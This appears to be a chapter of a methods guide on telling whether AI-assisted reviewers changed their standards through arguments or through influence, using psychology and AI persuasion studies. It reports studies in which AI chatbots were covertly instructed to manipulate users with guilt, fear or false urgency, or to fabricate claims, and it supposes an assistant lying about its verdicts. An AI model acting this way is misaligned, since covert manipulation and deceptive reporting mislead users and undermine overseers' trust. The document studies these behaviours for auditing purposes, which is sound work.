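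The study by Carro and colleagues shows that a protocol's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy people would get by deferring to an AI. Five AI models from leading companies answered the same kind of questions alone and got between 85% and 93% right. A person who had copied any of them would have done much better than the 57.6% that people achieved after reading a debate. The usual comparison with a consultant doesn't measure the effect of deference, because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

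Copying would also offer no protection if the AI system began to lie. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make this point with a protocol in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. With a system that is already mostly truthful, this would score higher than any protocol that relies on a weak judge, although nobody is overseeing the system at all. They propose measuring how much better the AI does by arguing for the truth:

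score difference = ln(belief in the true answer when the AI argues for it) − ln(belief in the false answer when the AI argues for that)

If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything has a difference of zero, however accurate the AI is. In a small experiment with maths problems and an AI judge, debate had the largest difference of the protocols that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested.

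The manager therefore needs both measures. Suppose the reviewers are right about 65% of the anchor summaries when they work alone, as they were after three months with the assistant, and about 72% after a debate. If the assistant's own verdicts are right 80% of the time, its record justifies deferring to it, and people who did so would be right 8 points more often than after a debate. But if the assistant sometimes deliberately reported the opposite of what it had concluded, those verdicts would be right only 20% of the time. If it did this for more than about 13% of the summaries, people who copied it would do worse than people who judged the debate. The debate figure already includes the effect of lying, because one of the two systems argues for the wrong verdict on every summary.

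## Asking for the reasons and then withdrawing them

The tests described so far need recruits, control groups or a pair of debating systems. Asking the 40 reviewers why they now weigh sourcing more heavily would take only an afternoon. Suppose most of them answer that well-sourced summaries contain fewer errors. The shift was argument-driven if that belief caused it, but people often give a sensible reason for a judgment that something else produced. The manager should therefore test the answer by withdrawing the reason and seeing whether the reviewers return to their old standard.

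### How well people know what moved them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

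People also credit influences that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgments by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgment, which an outsider could do equally well. Reviewers who cite fewer errors as their reason may likewise be giving the reason anyone would expect.

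People may not know that their views have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high school students' views on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, groups of three like-minded students discussed the issue with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked for their original opinions, and warned that they would check, these students recalled opposing it all along. None said the discussion had changed their position. A control group remembered its earlier views accurately. The manager therefore needs the reviewers' ratings from the start of the three months, because reviewers who don't remember changing their minds can't explain why they did.

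#### What the critics say

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Smith and Miller objected in a 1978 reply that no evidence could refute the thesis as stated. They also reanalysed one of the studies behind it and found clear evidence that people had some access to their own mental processes.

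Another criticism is that the shoppers may have been right. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) points out that people may have compared the stockings one after another, from left to right. The order of comparison would then have caused the choice, and position would only have been correlated with that order. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first items they see. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking case, adds that not knowing what caused a decision process is different from not knowing the process itself.

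*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine features, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers inferred the actual weights from the choices. The average participant's reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all the choices and were paid to describe them accurately did less well, so the participants must have known something about their own choices that an observer couldn't work out.

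This result supports asking the reviewers how much weight they give sourcing, and the manager can check their answers against the grades they gave. It is much weaker evidence that they know why the weight rose. Morris and colleagues asked people which features they had used, all of which were in plain view, but not where their preferences came from. A reviewer could report the new weight perfectly and still be wrong about whether evidence or repetition had produced it.

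### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice-blindness experiments test people's explanations by secretly changing what they have to explain. In the first, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researcher used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

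Such an explanation is an example of confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes it as answering a question without knowing the answer and without meaning to deceive. People also confabulate about opinions that matter to them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers to moral questions, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers during a Swedish general election, on issues that divided the two main coalitions. The voters detected no more than 22% of the alterations.

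People who miss a switch may still have had a real opinion. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar study in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish team, found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in the unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have survived. The manager could therefore ask how confident reviewers are in each reason they give, though low confidence would be only a hint.

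A greater difficulty is that giving reasons for an opinion can strengthen it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), with 140 people in one experiment and 232 in another. They altered some of each person's answers to political questions. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to argue for them. People corrected about half of the alterations. Both groups' attitudes shifted toward the altered answers and remained so a week later, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments.

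Altering people's answers may also affect their memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people missed an alteration to one of their answers, that answer moved toward the false version on a later memory questionnaire 68% of the time, while 19% of unaltered answers changed.

Asking reviewers for their reasons could therefore strengthen a standard they didn't reach through reasons. The manager can measure this effect by interviewing only half the reviewers before the next test, which withdraws the reason they gave.

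### When the evidence is withdrawn

If a judgment depends on one piece of evidence, it should change when that evidence turns out to be worthless. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard tested this in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975). Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers later explained that they had decided on this feedback in advance, regardless of performance. People who had received good feedback still rated their ability higher than those who had received bad feedback. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. In a second experiment, the researchers also explained perseverance to participants, which generally eliminated the mistaken self-assessments.

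*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) studied a belief about a general relationship, which is more like a reviewer's belief about sourcing. Participants read about two firefighters whose records suggested either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then revealed that they had invented both cases, but participants kept believing in the relationship the cases had suggested. The researchers attribute this partly to explanations participants had already thought of, for example that a good firefighter must be bold, or must be careful. Each explanation still seemed plausible after participants learned that the cases were invented.

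Later experiments study the same problem with news reports. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard version, in which people read about a warehouse fire. One group reads that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire and later reads a correction. A second group reads the same claim but no correction, and a third never reads about the liquids. The corrected group usually relies on the false cause less than the uncorrected group, but often more than the group that never read about it. This remaining reliance is called the continued influence effect. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, it occurs even in people who remember the correction and in people who were warned about the effect beforehand.

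In a meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) estimated that misinformation still had a small average effect after it was corrected, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 points on the reviewers' scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 15. They also found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. All three may apply to reviewers who have used the same assistant for three months.

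The effect that remains after a correction also depends on how much the misinformation initially moved people. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found a lasting effect for negative misinformation but not for positive. The corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the negative misinformation had a larger effect to begin with. A tester who measures only the remaining effect could wrongly conclude that the correction worked better on the positive misinformation.

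### The reviewers lose their reason

In the four-group experiment, new reviewers who received both the argument for sourcing and the assistant's recommendation raised their ratings by 20 points. Suppose that, when asked why, they say that well-sourced summaries contain fewer errors, but an editor then checks a large sample and finds that they don't. After the manager tells the reviewers this, their ratings fall by 8 points, leaving them 12 points above where they started.

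The position-only group also moved 12 points. The simplest interpretation is that the argument produced the 8 points that disappeared and the recommendation produced the rest, except for the 2 points that occurred without either. Those 8 points agree with the argument's effect in the earlier experiment.

Although both figures are 12, the true difference between them could be about 4 points in either direction, with 100 reviewers in each group. The manager also needs some reviewers to rate sourcing a second time without hearing the correction, because ratings may slip back even without it.

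More importantly, the correction does more than remove a reason. A reviewer who never heard the argument may still have assumed that sources prevent some errors, and learning that they don't is evidence against sourcing. Well-informed reviewers should then end up below the position-only group, and might even fall below their own starting point, as people did when an AI system corrected the conspiracy beliefs it had induced. The position-only group should therefore hear the same correction. Suppose it gives these results:

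| Group | Movement before the correction | Movement after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and recommendation | 20 | 12 |
| Recommendation only | 12 | 7 |

The reviewers who had heard the argument are now 5 points above those who hadn't, compared with 8 before. Most of the argument's effect remains, although it seemed to have vanished in the first comparison. The 5 points are also more than we would expect from the average continued influence effect.

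The reviewers may have good grounds for their beliefs. The argument they read, that sources let readers check claims, holds even if well-sourced summaries contain no fewer errors, because a careful reader can use a source to find an error the reviewer missed. The original 40 reviewers have also had three months to discover other benefits, such as settling disputes with the developer more quickly. People often keep a habit for better reasons than the one that started it, so reviewers who keep a belief after losing their first reason for it aren't necessarily being stubborn.

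To distinguish this from perseverance, the manager can ask which reasons remain and withdraw or test those too. If reviewers say that sources help readers catch errors, the editor can give readers summaries with and without sources and count the errors they find. A reviewer who gives a new reason each time the last one fails, while the rating stays the same, is probably defending a standard that doesn't depend on any of them. But if the manager keeps going, they could argue the reviewers out of a sound standard. Reviewers may also accept a correction because their employer wants them to. To check for deference, the manager can tell some reviewers that the editor no longer thinks sourcing matters, without giving the error rates. If their ratings also fall by 8 points, deference could explain the drop.

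### Telling people how they were influenced

The retraction test targets reasons. To test for other causes, researchers can use a disclosure test, in which they tell people how something influenced them and see whether the effect remains. If reviewers mistook an assistant's repeated advice for independent confirmation, learning that it was a single piece of advice should reduce its effect.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested disclosure with 488 Americans who asked an AI chatbot for advice on topics such as overwork or trusting companies with their data. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful view. For 238 of the participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and participants could open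 a reply to see the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. The other 250 saw no disclosures.

On a scale from 0 to 100, belief moved 15.3 points toward the harmful view without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3. The disclosures reduced the shift even though the interface didn't tell people how to respond and many continued to cooperate. About 40% of the messages from people who saw the disclosures showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% confronted the system about its motives.

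This is good evidence that disclosure can prevent a shift, but the reviewers' shift has already happened. The experiment came closest to testing late disclosure at the end, when everyone learned of the hidden aim. The researchers didn't measure belief again, but they asked how far people intended to act on the advice, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who had received no earlier warning, the average fell from 4.24 to 3.63. Among those who had seen the disclosures during the conversation, it was already 3.23 before the final explanation and fell to 2.81 after it. Late disclosure therefore appears to have reduced people's intention to follow the advice by less than early disclosure did.

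The study also can't show whether the disclosures made people more discerning or just more distrustful, because the AI system was manipulative in both groups. An honest system with the same warnings might have lost influence too. There is some sign of wider distrust, since agreement that AI assistants in general have users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who saw the disclosures and hardly changed among the others (4.60 to 4.54).

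A manager would also struggle to produce such precise disclosures. Smith and colleagues took their tactic labels from the system's own plan for each reply. When two of them tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and an LLM's labels barely matched theirs. If a reviewer is wrongly told that a message was manipulative, the test itself has misled them.

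#### Effects that survive disclosure

Studies of nudges show that people can know about an influence and still follow it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. One option was already selected. They told some people about this default beforehand and others afterwards, and gave them a chance to revise their choices. The default still affected what people chose. Bruns and colleagues (2018) also found that disclosing a default contribution to climate protection didn't significantly weaken its effect.

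These people may have been content with the default, so there was nothing to undo. They may also have found reasons for their first choice while making it, as participants did in the firefighter study. Or they may have accepted that defaults influence people in general without believing that this one had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson describe this last reaction in participants who took a placebo pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling. These participants tolerated four times as much electric current as others did, apparently because they blamed the pill for symptoms of fear. When the researchers explained this, participants typically found the idea interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, but not to them.

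Disclosure can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. So a change in judgment that persists after disclosure may not rest on good reasons.

The reviewers' manager can narrow down the explanations by varying when people learn about the influence. Suppose the developer set the assistant to recommend sourcing without checking whether it helps. The manager tells one position-only group this before they read the recommendation and another group afterwards. If the first group moves only about 2 points, like the reviewers who received neither argument nor recommendation, then people understand the disclosure and can act on it. If the second group stays 9 points above its starting point, the disclosure didn't remove the recommendation's effect. The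 manager would then need to ask those reviewers what reasons they had thought of since reading the recommendation, and test those too.

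## Reading the record when no experiment can be run

By the time anyone asks why the 40 reviewers changed, some of them may have left, and the rest may not remember what they first thought of sourcing. The manager may also have no new reviewers to experiment on, and so has only the assistant's messages, the reviewers' grades and the dates of both. The manager can code the messages for how the assistant tried to persuade, use the dates to see when judgments moved, and estimate how much of the change came about through the argument. But nobody assigned the reviewers to different messages at random, so every comparison has more than one possible explanation.

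### Coding the messages

Coding a message means comparing it with written definitions and recording which features it contains. The manager needs codes for reasons, such as whether a claim is accurate and relevant to the value of sourcing, and codes for manipulative cues, such as making a reviewer feel guilty about an earlier grade.

At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested a scheme for coding cues (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro, an LLM that was secretly arguing for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. In some conversations, the researchers had told the model to use manipulative cues. In others, they had given it only the covert goal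 and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

The researchers used an LLM to count eight cues in the public policy conversations: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The table compares the counts with two measures of belief change. A belief "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least halfway to full agreement.

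| Public policy experiments | Responses with a cue | Beliefs that strengthened | Odds of switching sides, compared with cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to use cues | 30.3% | 56% | 2.10 |
| Model given only a covert goal | 8.8% | 55% | 1.83 |
| Cards, no AI | Not applicable | 47% | 1 |

Talking with the model changed more beliefs than reading the cards did. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues but made no significant difference to how many beliefs changed. The instruction could still have a modest effect, since the one-point gap in strengthened beliefs has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 6 points.

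The instruction did make some difference in the finance and health experiments. In finance, 49% of beliefs strengthened with the instruction and 42% without it. In health, 55% of people who had preferred the other supplement switched with the instruction and 41% without it. The researchers didn't count cues in those conversations because they had checked the LLM's coding only on public policy. The cues may have caused these differences, or the instruction may have changed the model's arguments in other ways.

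Particular cues also had mixed associations with belief change. In the public policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The direction of causation is also unclear. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is resisting, in which case these appeals would be associated with less belief change even if they were somewhat persuasive.

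Counting cues therefore shows what a system attempted, but not what worked. If the reviewers' assistant often appealed to guilt, the manager would have good reason to replace it but still wouldn't know why the reviewers changed their minds. A transcript without cues wouldn't clear the assistant either, because none of the eight cues covers plain repetition or a one-sided choice of true facts, and an assistant that favours sourcing could easily use both.

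The counts are uncertain. The LLM's coding was 94.8% accurate against experts' labels on clear examples, but on a harder set, made up largely of borderline cases, its labels matched people's only 57.3% of the time. Experts agreed more with the LLM (0.15) than with lay raters (−0.05), but both figures are low on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

False alarms matter most when cues are rare. The results on clear examples imply that the LLM flagged about 4.6% of the cases that contained no cue. If 5 in every 100 of the assistant's messages to the reviewers contain a cue, an LLM with the same error rates would flag about nine in every 100, and nearly half of those flags would be wrong. The manager should have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages, without telling them which reviewers changed their standard.

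Simulated conversations are a poor substitute for missing transcripts. When Akbulut and colleagues had an LLM play the participant, the share of responses with cues more than doubled in both conditions, to 64.5% with the instruction to manipulate and 22.3% without it.

### Counting the claims

Coders can count reasons as well as cues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values. GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

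The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, though its interval was 0.05 to 0.99. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

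The extra claims were less reliable. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate in the fact-checking. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was instructed to supply information and 78% when it used other strategies. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. The researchers also had two open-source models, one small and one large, generate several possible replies and send the one that a separate model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 points on average and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

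The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign across the conditions that inaccurate claims added to persuasion, after controlling for the total number of claims.

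Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, suggest three ways a large number of facts could persuade people. Each claim may persuade a little, more claims may raise the chance that a person sees a convincing one, or people may treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The last would be an influence-driven shift, because any claims would have the same effect.

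Some of their results fit that explanation. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also had little idea when a persuader was wrong, as a persuader's share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. But these results don't settle the matter, because someone can weigh a false claim carefully and believe it because they can't check it.

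The manager therefore shouldn't infer from a transcript full of facts that the facts persuaded anyone. It is more informative to compare messages that are similar in length and number of claims but differ in whether those claims are relevant and well supported. If reviewers' grades moved equally after both kinds, the quality of the reasons probably mattered little.

### Following belief turn by turn

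Totals for a whole conversation don't show when someone changed their mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from an AI persuader. An LLM scored each message from 0 to 2 for reasoning, emotional appeal and attempts to establish the speaker's credibility.

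In 84 conversations about whether social media make people stupid, participants followed two broad patterns. About half barely changed their views, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. A rating taken only at the end would have missed both the early shift and the partial reversal. In a separate group of 32 people, messages that tried harder to establish credibility were associated with less persuasion. The same association appeared in 750 older debates, but neither result shows that the appeals to credibility made the messages less persuasive.

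The team also built a simulated listener. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with probabilities, in which a change to one belief affects the others. For example, someone who comes to believe that short videos reduce attention span should also become more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. An LLM splits each message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction and how strongly. For a supporting claim, the update is:

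odds of the belief afterwards = odds before × (1 + f × u)

Here f combines the claim's relevance with the listener's susceptibility to its style of rhetoric, and u runs from 0 for a neutral claim to 1 for one that fully supports the belief. An opposing claim divides the odds instead. If f is 0.5 and u is 0.8, a supporting claim multiplies the odds by 1.4, raising a belief held at 50% to about 58%.

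Moore and colleagues compared this listener with real people and with two ordinary LLMs playing the part, one of which had a description of the network in its instructions:

| Test | Bayesian listener | Ordinary LLM | LLM told of the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How human the responses seemed to an LLM judge, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a real person's beliefs from the same starting point | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
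| Extra movement when the persuader only repeated the claim, compared with real arguments | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | Not tested |

The prediction test is the most relevant to an audit, and the differences on it are tiny. The error in the "People" column comes from using one person to predict another with similar starting beliefs. The paper calls the result a pilot signal. Another LLM gave the high score for seeming human, and it may not detect errors in the simulated beliefs.

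The repetition test assumes that a realistic listener should resist a persuader who only restates a claim. That may be true of a four-turn debate, but a meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found that, in many experiments, repeating a claim made people believe it more. A simulation built to resist repetition could lead investigators to wrongly clear an assistant that had swayed its reviewers by repeating itself.

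The reviewers' own dated grades are a better guide, though a rough one, because the reviewers did not rate sourcing after each message. Suppose the assistant gave its argument for sourcing to 20 reviewers in week 3 and to the other 20 in week 8, while repeating "check the sources" to everyone throughout. If the argument matters, the weight reviewers give to sourcing should rise in the first group after week 3 and in the second only after week 8. If repetition matters, it should rise gradually in both groups from the start. A single reviewer's grades are too noisy to show this, so the manager would have to average the grades within each group.

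The comparison works only if the timing was unrelated to the reviewers. For example, an assistant may explain the value of sources just after a reviewer has missed a false citation, and the mistake itself may have changed the reviewer's mind. A new guideline in week 3 could cause the same jump, though it should affect both groups.

Grades from reviewers who stopped using the assistant would also help. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recontacted people five to ten months after their conversations with an AI and found that its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If former users still weigh sourcing as heavily after that long, something besides the original messages, such as habit or good experience with references, probably maintains the standard.

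### Estimating how much passed through the argument

Mediation analysis divides an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate step, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. In the reviewer example, the mediator is how well reviewers recall the assistant's argument. The manager also needs a comparison group, so suppose that 40 similar reviewers worked without the assistant over the same three months. The method fits two equations:

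recall = constant + a × contact

change in rating = constant + c × contact + b × recall

Contact is 1 for reviewers who used the assistant and 0 for the others. So a is how much contact raises recall, and b is how much further ratings moved, for each extra unit of recall, among reviewers with the same contact. The part of the effect that passes through recall is:

indirect effect = a × b

The remainder, c, is the direct effect. It includes everything that doesn't show up in recall, such as deference and repetition.

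Suppose contact raised ratings by 18 points, as the argument and recommendation together did in the four-group experiment. Suppose it also raised recall by 0.5 units, and each unit of recall is associated with an 8-point higher rating. The indirect effect through recall is then 0.5 × 8 = 4 points, or 22% of the 18. The experiment's estimate of the argument's share was 42%.

The gap could be due to chance. If the standard deviation is 1 unit for recall and 15 points for changes in rating, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from about 0 to 8 points, which just includes the experiment's 7.5. The true shares may also differ, because the experiment used new reviewers who read the messages once.

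Random errors in measuring recall would make the estimate too low. A reviewer who knows the argument well may explain it badly, and one who doesn't may guess it. These errors don't bias a, but they make it harder to tell reviewers with good recall from those with poor recall, which shrinks b. If only 53% of the variation in recall scores among reviewers with the same contact reflected real differences, the true b would be 8 ÷ 0.53, or about 15. The indirect effect would then be 7.5 points, the same as in the experiment. Some reviewers may also have been persuaded by an argument they have since forgotten, and a recall score misses that effect.

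The more serious difficulty is the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Conscientious reviewers may remember more of what they read and also come to value sources for reasons of their own, which would make the estimate of b too high. Sceptical reviewers may have pressed the assistant for its reasons, and so remember the argument well but have changed their judgment less, which would make the estimate too low. The table shows how different true values of b could produce the same estimate of 8.

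| What lies behind the estimate of 8 | True b | Indirect effect | Share of 18 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 8 | 4 | 22% |
| Noisy recall scores | 15 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Conscientious reviewers recall more and move more anyway | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| Sceptical reviewers recall more and move less | 12 | 6 | 33% |

Assigning contact at random would not solve this problem, because reviewers with the same contact would still differ in recall for individual reasons. Adjusting for conscientiousness helps if the manager measured it before the three months began. Trust is harder to adjust for when the assistant created it. Reviewers who came to trust the assistant may have read its arguments more closely and also followed its recommendations without relying on those arguments. Adopting a standard can also come first, since someone who has already adopted it will find arguments for it easier to remember.

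Hackenburg and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their 2026 study. When they adjusted for the number of claims in a conversation, the AI's advantage over human persuaders disappeared, as would happen if the claims explained the whole advantage. But conversations with more claims may have differed in other ways. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. This is stronger evidence because the researchers imposed the limit themselves, but the limit changed the length and speed of messages as well as the number of claims.

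They also coached elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims but gained only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Even this small gain is consistent with the other results if persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims. In that case, the experiment with the limited AI implies a gain of about 1.6 points, which is well inside the interval.

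A manager with only a record should therefore report the 22% together with the range of answers that plausible errors would give. The range may be too wide to decide anything, but the analysis can still rule out extreme claims. The argument could account for more than half of the 18 points only if the true b exceeded 18, more than twice the estimate. Anyone who claims that it did should explain what could have hidden so large an effect.

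### What to log in advance

Most of these gaps come from information that nobody kept. An organisation that expects its evaluators' standards to change can keep it from the start:

- Every message the assistant shows, word for word, with the time, the reviewer, the model version and the model's instructions. Versions matter because Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasion and by about 12.5 percentage points in accuracy.
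- What each reviewer did with a message, including which references they opened. A message on the screen is not necessarily one that anybody read.
- Ratings of how much sourcing should count, before first contact with the assistant and at fixed intervals afterwards. Asking after every message may change the answers, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge.
- All grades with their dates, including grades on hidden anchor items, and any later corrections to the summaries.
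- Reviewers' recall of the arguments and their reasons in their own words, collected from a random half of the team, since explaining a view can strengthen it. Two recall questions a few days apart would show how noisy the scores are.
- Traits that might affect both recall and standards, such as experience, care with detail and trust in AI, measured before the assistant arrives.
- Other events that could change a standard, such as new guidelines, training sessions, changes in pay and updates to the system that writes the summaries.

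Reviewers should know about the logging and who can read the logs. If they think their explanations will count against them, they will write what the manager wants to hear.

The most valuable entry is a record of something the organisation decided by chance. It could draw lots for the week in which each reviewer starts using the assistant, or have the software attach reasons to a random selection of recommendations. Either is easy to arrange at the outset, and a later auditor could then compare reviewers who differed only because of the random assignment.

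## Following a standard through successive groups of evaluators

As some of the 40 reviewers leave, those who remain teach the new recruits what a good summary looks like. The developer may also train an AI system on the old grades and use it to guide the newcomers. A standard that came from one assistant can therefore outlast the assistant and everyone who used it, and by then people know it only as accepted practice.

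Testing each handover separately can miss this. Suppose the assistant swayed the first group by repeating "check the sources" without giving a reason. When these reviewers train a second group, they explain that a source lets a reader check a claim. The explanation is sincere and true, and it persuades the second group to give sourcing more weight. If the manager ran the four-group experiment on this handover, the explanation might account for nearly all of the second group's shift.

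But if the assistant had repeated "keep it short", the first group would have taught brevity and explained, just as sincerely, that readers skip long summaries. The second group might well have accepted that too. Its members responded to reasons, but the assistant's slogan determined which reasons they heard. As in the test of two standards, their agreement is weak evidence for the standard if a worse one would have been almost as easy to explain.

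### What survives when the members change

In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell tested how long a group would keep an arbitrary norm after the people who introduced it had left. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People normally estimated the movement at about 4 inches, but confederates posing as participants said 15 or 16. The researchers then replaced the members one at a time, starting with the confederates. Estimates stayed exaggerated for several replacements after the last confederate left, but fell sharply toward the normal figure in every version of the experiment.

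MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that this norm collapsed because it was so far-fetched. They repeated the experiment with groups of four high school students, using two norms that allowed more variation. In each round, every member gave 30 estimates aloud, and then a newcomer replaced one member. These were the results once the confederates had left:

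| Rounds without confederates | Norm of 9–15 inches: average estimate | Estimates within the norm | Norm of 15–21 inches: average estimate | Estimates within the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| Fourth | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| Eighth | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

Groups that never had a confederate averaged between 3.8 and 6.0 inches in each round. If the longest-serving member always left first, nobody in the fourth round had ever sat with a confederate, yet 72% of the estimates still fell within the milder norm. The average under that norm never changed by more than 1.7 inches from one round to the next. Someone who compared only neighbouring rounds would have seen small changes, all in the right direction, even though the groups' estimates were still about twice the normal size.

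The evidence is limited, since MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups for each norm and the students had no other way to judge the light. But an arbitrary norm can also last in a task with a clear goal. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, in which groups of three had to choose numbers that added up to a target without talking. The researchers assigned each group an easy or a difficult procedure and replaced its members over 11 generations. Groups dropped the difficult procedures by the fourth generation but kept the easy ones throughout, although other procedures would have been just as easy. Reviewers may likewise keep a bad standard, such as counting references, because it takes less effort than opening them.

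Chains can also change a standard that nobody has tampered with. Psychologists use the term iterated learning for a process in which each person learns from examples that the previous learner produced. In a simple model, each group combines what it learns with what it would have assumed anyway:

next group's standard = r × previous group's standard + (1 − r) × what the group would have assumed anyway

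Here r is the share of the previous standard that each group adopts. If r is below 1 and every group starts with the same assumptions, the standard converges to those assumptions wherever it began. More general models, in which learners update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, give a similar result under certain conditions.

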